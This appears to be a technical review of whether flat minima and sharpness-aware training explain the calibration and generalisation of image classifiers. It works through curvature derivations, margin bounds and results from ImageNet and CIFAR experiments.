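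The relation between slopes and curvature can be very different on test images than on training images. With two classes and probability $q$ on the true class, an image's squared error is $(1-q)^2$ and its uncertainty is $q(1-q)$. Their ratio, $(1-q)/q$, is about 0.01 when $q=0.99$ and 99 when $q=0.01$. Shoham and colleagues observe that the corresponding ratio for whole networks tends to zero on overfitted training data but grows without limit on new data if the network is confidently wrong. They conclude that training data alone is not enough to estimate the ratio.

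The batch size used in the calculation also affects the value of some measures. Finding the worst weight change separately for each small batch and averaging the results gives a value at least as high as using one change for all the data, because each batch gets the change that raises its loss most. The same is true of the largest eigenvalue. The trace is an average over images, so splitting the data into equal batches doesn't affect it. For Fisher–Rao, averaging before squaring lowers the value. For example, if two images have inner products of −0.2 and 0.4, the mean of their squares is 0.10, but the square of their mean is 0.01.

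Relative Flatness describes only the layer it is computed for. Mason-Williams and colleagues compute it for the last layer, so their values give no direct information about steep directions in earlier layers. They also found that it needed the most computing resources of all their measures. On CIFAR-100 they could use only 20% of the training images, and on TinyImageNet it exceeded the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor however few images they used. This limit seems to come from the general-purpose software, which computes the Hessian blocks explicitly. For the last layer with cross-entropy loss, Opazo gives an exact formula that needs only each image's features and probabilities.

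### Why loss plots can disagree

Papers on flat minima often plot the loss as a landscape with a valley around the trained network. Researchers pick two random directions in weight space, scale them to match the size of the network's weights, and compute the loss on a grid along them. Mason-Williams and colleagues used 51 steps in each direction, from −1 to 1. In their plots, regularised networks often had broader valleys in some directions than the baseline, even where they were sharper by Fisher–Rao and Relative Flatness.

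This is partly because a plot along two directions can show little of a loss surface that has millions. The curvature along a random direction is close to the average, so the plot almost entirely misses a few very steep directions. Of the two 1,000-weight networks above, A would look like the wider valley in such a plot, although its steepest curvature is 100 times that of B.

The plot and the average-case measure also cover different distances. With the usual scaling, a step from 0 to 1 on either axis of the plot moves each group of weights by a distance equal to its own length, while the average-case measure moves all the weights together by 0.00025. A valley can easily be narrow at the bottom and wide higher up, so the two can differ and both be accurate, because they describe different parts of the valley.

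The plots can also hide large differences in sharpness. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that plots of the same augmentation-trained network looked much alike whether they used clean or augmented images, yet this choice changed ResNet-18's average-case sharpness twelvefold.

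## How confidence ties curvature to calibration error

The curvature of cross-entropy loss falls as a network becomes more confident, whether or not its predictions are correct. Sharpness therefore tends to fall late in training, as confidence rises. Whether calibration also improves depends on how closely the higher confidence matches the network's accuracy.

### Deriving the Gauss–Newton matrix

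Take one image with true class $t$. As a function of the logits, its loss is

$$\ell=-z_t+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The derivative with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k-y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again gives

$$\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial z_k\,\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}p_k(1-p_k) & \text{if } j=k,\\ -p_kp_j & \text{if } j\neq k.\end{cases}$$

These are the entries of the matrix $P(p)=\mathrm{Diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. The label drops out because $y_k$ is a constant. The loss therefore curves just as little in the logits when the network is confidently wrong about an image as when it is confidently right.

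To get from logits to weights, move the weights by a small amount $\delta$. The logits of image $i$ change by about $J_i\delta$, so the curvature in the logits adds $\tfrac12(J_i\delta)^{\top}P(p_i)(J_i\delta)$ to the loss. Averaging over the images gives the Gauss–Newton matrix:

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^{\top}P(p_i)\,J_i.$$

The logit derivatives $J_i$ measure how far a change in the weights moves the logits, and $P(p_i)$ measures how sharply the loss curves as the logits move. Every entry of $P(p)$ is either a probability times one minus itself or a product of the probabilities of two different classes, so all the entries go to zero as one probability approaches 1. For the cat picture's logits of 2, 1 and 0, the diagonal of $P(p)$ adds up to 0.49. Doubling the logits lowers this sum to 0.23, and quadrupling them lowers it to 0.036.

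### Raising the margin with two classes

With two classes, $P(p)$ depends only on $p(1-p)$, and image $i$ contributes $p_i(1-p_i)\,g_ig_i^{\top}$ to the average, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the difference between its two logits.

Suppose a network classifies every training image correctly and by the same margin. It classifies 90% of the test images correctly, and its confidence on every test image, right or wrong, is the same as on the training images. In the table, the margin is the predicted class's lead over the other class.

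| Margin | Confidence | $p(1-p)$ | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.269 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.019 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.082 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.098 |

Raising the margin from 2 to 6 increases the confidence from 0.881 to 0.998 and cuts $p(1-p)$ about 43-fold. Training ECE falls too, because training accuracy is 100% and any increase in confidence brings it closer to that. Test ECE rises from about 0.02 to 0.10, because only 90% of test predictions are correct and the confidence is now well above that. $p(1-p)$ doesn't depend on the labels, so it falls 43-fold on the test images as well.

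Below a margin of 2.2, the network is underconfident on the test images as well, so test ECE and curvature both fall as the margin grows. The correlation between sharpness and test ECE can therefore be positive or negative at the same test accuracy, depending on the range of margins compared.

### Why curvature falls by less than the confidence factor

The 43-fold fall carries over to the whole curvature only if the logit derivatives stay the same, and they usually don't. Tripling the last layer's weights, for example, triples every margin. The logit derivatives with respect to those weights are the layer's input features, which don't change. But a change in an earlier layer now passes through weights three times as large and moves the logits three times as far. Curvature depends on the square of that movement, so in the earlier layers it is multiplied by 9 and divided by 43, a net fall of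 about 4.7-fold. The largest eigenvalue over all layers falls by between 4.7-fold and 43-fold.

At small margins, scaling up the last layer increases the curvature in the earlier layers, because the squared derivatives there grow faster than $p(1-p)$ shrinks. For example, doubling the last layer to raise the margin from 1 to 2 multiplies the squared derivatives by four and cuts $p(1-p)$ by a little less than half, so the curvature roughly doubles. Further scaling lowers the curvature only once the margin exceeds about 2.4.

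*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports both effects in real training. The researchers trained one network to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 and another on all ten classes. In both, the largest eigenvalue of the average of $J_i^{\top}J_i$, which leaves out the probabilities, rose throughout training. Near the end, the margins of ten tracked images grew and their values of $p(1-p)$ shrank. Gauss–Newton sharpness then dropped, and the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian dropped almost identically. The researchers explain that once a network classifies most images correctly, gradient descent can easily raise the margins of all those images by scaling up the last layer. The late drop in sharpness therefore doesn't require the network to classify images differently.

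Temperature scaling reverses this process. Dividing the last layer's weights by 2.73 in the network with a margin of 6 lowers the margin to 2.2 and test ECE from 0.098 to zero. The predicted classes stay the same, but curvature rises about 36-fold in the last layer and about fivefold in the earlier ones, so the better-calibrated network is much sharper.

Measures that are invariant to layer rescaling also have this problem. For example, Relative Flatness in the last layer contains $p(1-p)$. Tripling the two class rows raises the margin from 2 to 6 and multiplies their squared distance by nine, but $p(1-p)$ shrinks by more than that, so the measure still falls about 4.7-fold. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) gives a similar warning in a study of grokking, in which a network generalises only long after it has fitted its training data. A related last-layer proxy can change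 substantially with confidence or scale while the classifier stays the same. A change in the proxy during training is therefore not enough to show that the network reached the generalising solution because it was flat.

### An early warning from weight decay

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, used the same dependence on confidence to question flatness as a predictor of test accuracy. His starting point was a chain of three weights with an exponential loss, which resembles cross-entropy when the loss is low. If the margin is $w_1w_2w_3$, the trace of the Hessian is

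$$\bigl(w_1^2w_2^2+w_1^2w_3^2+w_2^2w_3^2\bigr)\,e^{-w_1w_2w_3}.$$

Larger weights increase the polynomial factor and shrink the exponential one, and eventually the exponential shrinks faster than the polynomial grows. Increasing all three weights from 1.5 to 2 roughly triples the polynomial but divides the exponential by 102, so the trace falls from 0.52 to 0.016. Granziol therefore expected weight decay, which keeps weights small, to produce sharper networks, even though it usually improves test accuracy.

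His experiments agreed. Some of them use the Frobenius norm, which combines the sizes of all the Hessian's eigenvalues:

| Network and data | Held-out accuracy, without → with weight decay | Sharpness, without → with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 93.5% → 94.1% | largest eigenvalue 12.3 → 15.8 |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 94.4% → 96.7% | Frobenius norm 0.12 → 0.16 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 73.1% → 77.4% | Frobenius norm 0.00005 → 0.003 |

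A WideResNet on CIFAR-100 gained more than 5 points of accuracy from weight decay, while its largest eigenvalue grew almost 30-fold.

The logistic regression is the clearest of these cases, although its sharpness rose by only 29%. Its logits are weighted sums of pixels, so their derivatives with respect to the weights are the pixel values, which don't change with the weights. The change in curvature therefore came from the predicted probabilities. The much larger ratios in the residual networks could also come from batch normalisation, because smaller weights in networks that use it raise the measured curvature even if the function stays the same.

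That second cause also complicates Granziol's comparison of training methods. He trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with SGD and with Gadam, which adapts the step size for each weight and averages the weights late in training. Gadam reached higher validation accuracy with a largest Hessian eigenvalue almost 40 times that of SGD, at nearly equal training accuracy. But the two runs used different kinds and amounts of weight decay. Granziol concluded that research on generalisation should abandon the Hessian's trace, Frobenius norm and largest eigenvalue. His results show that confidence can distort sharpness, but he didn't measure calibration, so they don't show how sharpness relates to ECE.

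### Sharpness and ECE over a training run

The most direct study of that relation is *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026. The researchers trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded ECE and Gauss–Newton sharpness throughout training, both on these images and on 5,000 held-out ones. They used six optimisers (methods of updating the weights), each at four learning rates, and repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100:

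- gradient descent (GD), which uses all training images at every step
- SGD
- SAM, which Tan and colleagues credit with counteracting overconfidence
- AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight
- Muon, which rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally
- BulkSGD, which removes the part of the gradient that lies along the sharpest directions

On the training images, ECE and sharpness peaked and then decayed together. The peak came near the edge of stability, where sharpness is about $2/\eta$ for learning rate $\eta$. On a quadratic loss with curvature $a$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta a$, so if $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots and lands further from the minimum than it started. At a learning rate of 0.01, this limit is 200. In many networks, sharpness rises to about this limit and stays there for a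 while before growing confidence lowers it.

Sharpness and ECE are less closely linked on new images. As margins grow, training ECE vanishes, but the researchers note that test ECE can stay high or even rise. The abstract's statement that ECE "closely tracks" sharpness throughout optimisation therefore need not hold outside the training set. Their clearest example is Muon, which they say produces very large margins on training images that collapse when the image changes slightly. The two-class example shows how ECE and sharpness can diverge, because once confidence on new images exceeds accuracy, test ECE rises while the confidence factor keeps falling.

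The researchers compared SAM with Muon and BulkSGD to separate two explanations. If calibration improves because training reaches a flat minimum, SAM should help most, but if it improves because the optimiser limits movement along steep directions, Muon and BulkSGD should do better. Muon and BulkSGD improved calibration on the training images more reliably than SAM did.

BulkSGD, the more revealing of the two, removes the gradient's component along the steepest one, three or five directions. The loss still fell over 100,000 steps, but it oscillated violently, and sharpness rose into the thousands, far above its level under any other optimiser. An optimiser can therefore do well on training ECE without keeping sharpness low. These comparisons count against flatness as the cause of good training calibration, but they can't isolate a different cause, because switching optimisers changes the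 whole path through weight space. The abstract therefore overstates them when it calls them causal tests that confirm the mechanism. Good training calibration is also a modest achievement, since any network that fits its training images with near-total confidence has it.

### What the margin theorems guarantee

The researchers also proved that training ECE and sharpness depend on a common quantity. Suppose a network with $K$ classes classifies all its training images correctly, with margins $m_1,\dots,m_N$. Let $Q$ be the average of $e^{-m_i}$, and let $C$ be an upper limit on the size of the logit derivatives. Then

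$$\frac{Q}{K}\le \mathrm{ECE}\le (K-1)\,Q,\qquad \lambda_{\max}(G)\le 2C^2(K-1)\,Q\le 2C^2K(K-1)\,\mathrm{ECE}.$$

Every prediction is correct, so the accuracy in each bin is 1 and ECE equals one minus the average confidence for any choice of bins. For a single image, one minus the confidence lies between $e^{-m}/K$ and $(K-1)e^{-m}$, and averaging over images gives the bounds on ECE. The largest eigenvalue of $P(p)$ is at most twice one minus the confidence, or 0.02 at a confidence of 0.99. Multiplying this bound by the largest possible squared logit derivative, $C^2$, gives the bound on sharpness.

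The theorem offers only limited support for flat minima. A network with low training ECE must be fairly flat, provided its logit derivatives are not too large, and a very sharp network must have high training ECE. But the theorem also allows a flat network to have high ECE, because it sets no lower bound on sharpness. The bounds on ECE are also wide. With ten classes, the upper bound is 90 times the lower one.

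A second theorem covers any data, including test images that the network gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{ECE}\le (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr],\qquad \lambda_{\max}(G)\le 2C^2(K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr].$$

The researchers usually write the bounds with the robust margin, the smallest margin within a set distance of the image, which makes them looser still. A misclassified image has a margin of zero or less, so it adds a term of at least 1 to the average of $e^{-m}$. With ten classes, the bound on ECE is then at least nine times the error rate. Once the error rate passes 1/9, about 11%, the bound exceeds 1, which is already the maximum possible ECE.

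Confident mistakes make the bound useless much earlier. In the two-class example, with 90% test accuracy, raising the margin from 2 to 6 increases the bound from 0.86 to about 40, while the true ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.10. The curvature bound grows by the same factor if $C$ is fixed, although $p(1-p)$ on the same images falls. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound on ECE, the average of one minus the true class's probability, which never exceeds 1. But this bound falls from 0.20 to 0.10 as the true ECE rises. The researchers acknowledge that their bounds can exceed 1 and can be loose for confidently wrong networks, and they offer a label-free version of the curvature bound that uses the predicted class's lead.

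They also removed the confidence factor by retraining with squared error on the logits. The second derivative of this loss is constant, so sharpness doesn't fall as the fit improves. In the experiments, neither sharpness nor training ECE collapsed. Squared error pushes the true class's logit towards 1 and the other nine towards 0, and softmax turns those logits into a confidence of only 0.23. A network that fits every training image exactly is therefore severely underconfident. This happens because softmax is applied to logits that were trained towards 0 and 1. The researchers instead attribute it to squared error not being a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score for predicting the true probabilities, but squared error on probabilities is a proper scoring rule.

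### From one run to different networks

Even if sharpness and ECE rise and fall together during training, the flatter of two finished networks may not be the better calibrated one. Suppose network A's ECE is always 0.001 times its sharpness, and network B's is always 0.004 times its sharpness. The correlation within each run is exactly 1. But if A finishes at a sharpness of 40 and B at 20, their ECEs are 0.04 and 0.08, so the flatter network has twice the ECE.

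The margin theorems allow for this, because the limit $C$ on the logit derivatives can differ from one network to the next. High correlations are also easy to get within a training run, because anything that depends on the margins changes as they grow. Only a comparison of finished networks can show whether the flatter ones are better calibrated. In the comparisons by Mason-Williams and colleagues, networks at sharper minima were sometimes better calibrated.

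### Training for robust margins

Large margins on the training images don't guarantee good test calibration. CalMO, a loss from the same researchers as the margin theorems, is designed to make margins more robust by adding two penalties to cross-entropy. A three-step search looks for the most damaging small change to the image, and a consistency penalty applies if that change alters the network's prediction. A slope penalty applies when the margin changes steeply with the pixels.

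They trained ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 three times for each combination of loss and optimiser, with 10,000 updates per run. Training accuracy was at least 99.5% in every case.

| Optimiser | Training ECE, cross-entropy → CalMO | Test ECE, cross-entropy → CalMO | Test accuracy, cross-entropy → CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.081 → 0.056 | 75.2% → 80.1% |
| AdamW | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.061 → 0.045 | 80.7% → 83.2% |
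| Muon | 0.003 → 0.008 | 0.065 → 0.019 | 80.3% → 81.7% |
| SAM | 0.006 → 0.014 | 0.020 → 0.017 | 85.0% → 85.2% |

With all four optimisers, CalMO made calibration slightly worse on the training images and better on the test images. In the two-class example, calibration improved on the training data and got worse on the test data. A network that stays a little less certain of its training images has more realistic confidence on new ones. All eight error rates are well above 11%, so the ten-class bound on test ECE exceeds 1 for every network in the table.

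Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. With SGD and cross-entropy, ECE was 0.33 times the error rate. At that ratio, CalMO's lower error rate would have given an ECE of 0.065, which accounts for more than half of the drop to 0.056. With Muon, accuracy hardly changed and ECE still fell by 70%, so CalMO improved calibration itself. With SAM, the difference of 0.003 is smaller than the variation between runs.

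The effect of each penalty depended on the optimizer. With SGD, the slope penalty alone reduced ECE to 0.053, and with AdamW, the consistency penalty alone reduced it to 0.039, both slightly lower than with the two penalties combined. With Muon, both penalties were necessary, since either one alone left ECE near 0.05. Focal loss, an existing method that gives less weight to images the network already classifies well, was competitive with CalMO when used with SGD (ECE of 0.029) and AdamW (0.042), but was worse with Muon and much worse with SAM.

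The paper calls the slope penalty a flatness term, although the penalty concerns changes to the image rather than to the weights. The CalMO results are therefore evidence for robust margins, but they don't show that lowering sharpness in weight space improves test calibration.

### Why an estimate of the generalisation gap needs reasonable confidence

Overconfidence also limits what flatness can reveal about the generalisation gap. Shoham and colleagues start from a classical result for large samples: with $n$ training images and little regularisation, the expected gap in loss is about

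$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\mathbf{C}H^{-1}\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{C}$ is the average of $\nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^{\top}$ over the population from which the images come. Both $\mathbf{C}$ and the Gauss–Newton part of $H$ contain the logit derivatives. Between them, $\mathbf{C}$ has the squared errors the network actually makes, and $H$ has $P(p)$, the squared errors it should expect if its probabilities are right.

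If a network is calibrated, its actual and expected squared errors agree on average. For example, if 90% of predictions made at a confidence of 0.9 are correct, the mean squared error is $0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09$, which equals $p(1-p)$. If errors and uncertainty are also uncorrelated with the logit derivatives, $\mathbf{C}$ and $H$ cancel, and the trace counts the directions in which the loss curves. With weight decay, this count becomes the soft rank. If the network isn't calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by the ratio of actual to expected squared error.

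In the two-class example, raising the margin from 2 to 6 increases this ratio from 0.86 to 40 on test images and lowers it from 0.14 to 0.0025 on training images. At a margin of 6, the soft rank alone would underestimate the gap 40-fold, and correcting it with the training ratio would make it about 16,000 times too small. Shoham and colleagues prove that if a network gives the true class of every training image a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon < 1/2$, the training ratio is at most $2\epsilon$.

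To test how well flatness predicts the generalisation gap in practice, they trained two fully connected networks and a small convolutional one on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They varied the training set size, weight decay, batch size and learning rate, and computed each measure from training images using a close approximation to the Hessian. Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.84 for the soft rank, 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. Ignoring ties, this means the soft rank ordered 92% of pairs of networks correctly, while the largest eigenvalue ordered 54% correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

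One reason for the difference may be that the soft rank responds less to confidence. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.0001, a direction with a curvature of 1 adds 0.9999 to the soft rank. If growing confidence cuts that curvature 43-fold, the direction still adds 0.996, whereas its contribution to the trace falls 43-fold. The comparison also favours the soft rank because its formula contains the weight decay coefficient, which varied across the networks and can itself affect the gap. The trace and the largest eigenvalue don't include this coefficient. A measure based on the logarithm of the determinant also includes it, and did nearly as well as the soft rank, at 0.82.

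Shoham and colleagues then sorted the networks by the ratio of actual to expected squared error and recomputed the correlations within a moving window covering half of them. Flatness predicted the gap better among networks whose test ratio was close to 1, as it is in a calibrated network. The predictions were worse among the networks with the smallest training ratios, which had overfitted most, and those from the soft rank worsened the most.

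## What sharpness-aware training does to calibration

Networks trained with SAM are usually better calibrated on new images than networks trained the same way without it. This is the best evidence that seeking flat minima helps calibration, because it comes from an intervention, not just a correlation. It doesn't establish whether SAM does more than lower a network's overall confidence, or whether flatness causes the improvement.

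Tan and colleagues credit two earlier papers with reporting the effect. Zheng, Zhang and Mao's *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation* (2021) presents a method that, much like SAM, trains against harmful changes to the weights. Möllenhoff and Khan's *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (2023) connects SAM with Bayesian methods, which average over many weight settings that fit the data, so their predictions are less certain where those settings disagree. SAM keeps a single setting, but pushing down the highest loss within a radius of it also limits the average loss there, since the average can never exceed the highest.

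An explicitly Bayesian version of SAM doesn't necessarily calibrate better. Tan and colleagues tested Möllenhoff and Khan's variant, bSAM, and found an ECE of 1.82% on CIFAR-10, against 0.86% for plain SAM. On CIFAR-100, bSAM's ECE was 8.27%, worse than both plain SAM (2.11%) and ordinary training (3.95%). Tan and colleagues suspect that bSAM's extra settings make it hard to tune.

### Results on ImageNet

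In their largest tests, presented at ICLR 2026, Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers (ViTs) on ImageNet. They set aside a fifth of the validation images for early stopping and fitting the temperature, and tested on the rest. CSAM, their variant of SAM, gives less weight to images the network is already confident about.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
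|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD | 76.97% | 3.39% | 1.80% |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 77.32% | 1.52% | 1.54% |
| ResNet-50 | CSAM | 77.95% | 1.18% | 1.09% |
| ViT-S/32 | AdamW | 65.03% | 9.11% | 2.63% |
| ViT-S/32 | SAM | 69.21% | 3.04% | 1.18% |
| ViT-S/32 | CSAM | 70.01% | 2.88% | 0.92% |
| ViT-S/16 | AdamW | 71.35% | 9.72% | 3.66% |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 75.42% | 1.76% | 1.66% |
| ViT-S/16 | CSAM | 75.91% | 1.58% | 1.34% |

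Higher accuracy explains little of the drop in ECE. SAM cut ViT-S/16's error rate from 28.7% to 24.6%. If ECE had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 9.72% to about 8.3%, but it fell to 1.76%. In the ResNet-50, ECE more than halved even though accuracy hardly changed.

The same networks also did better on the three types of corruption that Tan and colleagues chose from ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities:

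| Network | Corruption | Accuracy, without → with SAM | ECE, without → with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | motion blur | 36.89% → 37.45% | 7.97% → 4.91% |
| ResNet-50 | defocus blur | 35.81% → 36.35% | 4.23% → 3.74% |
| ResNet-50 | impulse noise | 24.99% → 27.85% | 17.29% → 6.92% |
| ViT-S/32 | motion blur | 33.53% → 37.95% | 14.73% → 3.35% |
| ViT-S/32 | defocus blur | 32.87% → 36.09% | 12.28% → 6.27% |
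| ViT-S/32 | impulse noise | 26.48% → 33.36% | 19.57% → 7.89% |
| ViT-S/16 | motion blur | 37.40% → 43.36% | 14.14% → 2.92% |
| ViT-S/16 | defocus blur | 35.54% → 39.15% | 12.27% → 3.58% |
| ViT-S/16 | impulse noise | 24.26% → 28.93% | 18.63% → 5.02% |

SAM lowered ECE in all nine cases. Corruption cuts accuracy to between 25% and 40%, so a network that stays confident is badly overconfident. Lowering confidence on all images would reduce ECE here, so these results don't show that SAM lowers confidence specifically on the corrupted images the network misclassifies.

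The exact figures are also uncertain, since the ImageNet results seem to come from one run per setting. A second comparison in the same paper includes another ViT-S/32 trained with SAM, whose ECE was 7.33% under motion blur, 7.77% under defocus blur and 3.15% under impulse noise, compared with 3.35%, 6.27% and 7.89% for the first. Both models had far lower ECE than their baselines, so SAM does seem to lower ECE under these corruptions, but the size of the reduction for any one corruption remains uncertain.

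That second comparison also includes losses designed for calibration. A margin-based form of label smoothing (training towards targets slightly below 100%) had an ECE of 2.21% on clean images, a little better than SAM's 2.47%. Its ECE was 8.6 to 12.6% on the corrupted images, clearly worse than SAM's.

### SAM against other calibration methods on CIFAR-10

Tan and colleagues ran their broadest comparison with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using three random seeds per method. These are some of the results:

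| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.83% | 2.36% | 1.06% |
| Focal loss | 95.91% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| AdaFocal (focal loss of adaptive strength) | 95.78% | 0.91% | 0.97% |
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | 96.34% | 2.21% | 1.33% |
| MIMO (several subnetworks in one network) | 95.96% | 0.88% | 0.74% |
| BatchEnsemble (a cheap form of ensemble) | 95.92% | 1.91% | 0.41% |
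| SAM | 96.91% | 0.86% | 0.52% |
| CSAM | 96.97% | 0.50% | 0.47% |

Before temperature scaling, SAM's ECE differs from that of MIMO and AdaFocal by no more than the variation between seeds, and CSAM's is lower than all three. SAM also gains about a percentage point of accuracy, which is its clearer advantage. After scaling, BatchEnsemble has the lowest ECE, so Tan and colleagues' claim that CSAM always achieves the lowest calibration error holds only for unscaled networks.

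Some of the figures for the competing methods are doubtful. In another table, for the same kind of network and data, mixup has an ECE of 4.66% instead of 2.21%. DualFocal, another variant of focal loss, has 4.74% instead of 1.74%, although its accuracy is the same in both tables. SAM's ECE does not differ between the tables.

Ensembling can improve calibration more than SAM does. On CIFAR-10, a single ResNet-18 trained with SAM had an ECE of 3.24%, while an ensemble of five trained with SGD had an ECE of 1.84%. An ensemble of five trained with SAM had an even lower ECE of 1.09%.

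### How much is a correction of confidence

If SAM's advantage disappears after temperature scaling, SAM mainly corrected the network's overall confidence.

For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, scaling shrinks SAM's lead in ECE from 1.87 points to 0.26, so a correction of overall confidence accounts for 86% of the gain. Scaling didn't improve the SAM network at all, which suggests that its overall confidence was already about right. For the two transformers, the correction accounts for about three quarters of the gain. The lead shrinks from 6.07 to 1.45 points for ViT-S/32 and from 7.96 to 2.00 points for ViT-S/16. After scaling, the transformers trained without SAM still have more than twice the ECE of those trained with it.

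On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling removes almost all of SAM's calibration advantage over SGD. In a comparison of SAM variants, scaling reduced ECE from 13.14% to 1.64% for SGD and from 1.59% to 1.38% for SAM. ASAM, which applies SAM to adaptive sharpness, had an ECE of 6.48% before scaling, about four times SAM's, and 1.31% after. Ranking these methods by ECE before scaling therefore mostly reflects how close each method's average confidence is to its accuracy.

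Temperature scaling takes very little computation once a network has been trained, while SAM doubles the gradient computations during training. A user with labelled held-out data could scale an SGD-trained ResNet-50 to a calibration error of 1.80%, close to SAM's 1.52%. For ViT-S/16, the scaled baseline's error is still 3.66%, twice SAM's unscaled error, so SAM improves calibration more than scaling does.

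### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Scaling all logits by one number barely changes how a network's predictions rank by confidence, so if SAM improves that ranking, it must do more than correct overall confidence. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested whether SAM improves the ranking in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022). Their main score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for a useless ranking and 100% for a perfect one.

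Several popular calibration methods made the ordering worse. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-110 had an AUROC of 90.8%. Mixup lowered it to 86.9% and label smoothing to 81.9%. Zhu and colleagues found that these methods reduce confidence in both correct and wrong predictions, so the confidence scores of the two groups overlap more. Temperature scaling hardly changed the AUROC, even when they fitted the temperature on the test images.

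SAM raised the AUROC to 93.7%, as did stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from several points late in training and also tends to find flat minima. Zhu and colleagues tested four network designs on each of two datasets, and SAM raised the AUROC in all eight cases, by about 0.6 to 3 points. In an ordinarily trained network, the AUROC fell towards the end of training even as accuracy rose. Combining SAM with SWA largely removed that decline. On CIFAR-10-C, the combination raised the ResNet-110's AUROC from 79.5% to 84.7%.

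The proposed explanation is that correct predictions with large margins should stay correct when the weights change. Since a flat network's correct predictions do stay correct under such changes, flat networks should have a wider gap between their confidence when right and when wrong. This is plausible, but the experiments compare training methods, and the main results include no sharpness values. SAM and SWA also raise accuracy, which changes the set of mistakes used to compute the AUROC.

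The same experiments are an independent check on SAM's effect on ECE, which fell in seven of the eight cases. The exception was ConvMixer, a convolutional design that works on image patches, on CIFAR-100. Its ECE rose from 7.42% to 7.96%, well within the spread between runs. The improvement was often smaller than in the main results of Tan and colleagues. SAM lowered the ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 15.7% to 10.6%, while Tan and colleagues report a fall from 13.3% to 1.7% for a ResNet-56. They used a radius of 0.2 for that result. With radii of 0.05 and 0.1, their ResNet-56 had ECEs of 8.8% and 6.2%, respectively, so the choice of radius could explain much of the discrepancy.

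### The entropy argument

Tan and colleagues also offer a theory of why SAM lowers confidence. Let $p$ be the probability the network gives to an image's true class, and $\tilde p$ the same probability after SAM's step uphill. With a batch of one image and gradient $g$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$-\log\tilde p=-\log p+\rho\|g\|+\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\,u^{\top}Hu,$$

where $u$ is the direction of the step and $H$ is the Hessian at some point along it. If no eigenvalue of $H$ is below $-\|g\|/\rho$, the last term can cancel at most half of the middle one, and therefore

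$$\tilde p\le e^{-\rho\|g\|/2}\,p.$$

A step that raises the loss lowers the true class's probability, by an amount that grows with the radius $\rho$ and the size of the gradient. The condition on the eigenvalues must hold along the whole step. A small enough $\rho$ always satisfies it, but in practice $\rho$ is fixed, so Tan and colleagues measured the smallest eigenvalue while training a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and a ViT on ImageNet. They found the condition plausible at the usual radius, though a large radius can violate it. With larger batches, the result applies only to the geometric mean of the true-class probabilities in the batch, and the probability for a single image may rise.

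From this they derive a bound on the loss SAM minimises:

$$-\log\tilde p\;\ge\;-\log p-\lambda H(p)+H(\tilde p),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p},$$

where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is now an entropy, highest at $p=0.5$ and zero at 0 and 1. Because $\tilde p$ is below $p$, $\lambda$ is greater than 1. Tan and colleagues conclude that SAM puts more emphasis on raising $H(p)$ than on lowering $H(\tilde p)$, and so pulls $p$ away from 0 and 1. They find that $\lambda$ grows late in training, when overconfidence is worst.

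The inequality doesn't support that conclusion by itself, because it only bounds the loss from below, and the loss can fall without the bound falling. The bound is also very loose. With $p=0.9$ and $\tilde p=0.8$, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is −0.04, which is uninformative because cross-entropy is never negative. The two entropy terms never sum to more than zero, so the bound is weaker than the obvious fact that a step uphill raises the loss.

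SAM can increase confidence faster than gradient descent does. For example, suppose a two-class network's margin on its only image is $w_1w_2$ and both weights equal 2, so the margin is 4 and the confidence is 0.982. With $\rho=0.05$, SAM's perturbation lowers the true class's probability to 0.979, consistent with the lemma. The gradient for each weight has magnitude 0.0405 at the perturbed weights and 0.0360 at the original ones, and a descent step using either gradient increases the margin. SAM therefore raises this network's confidence about 13% faster.

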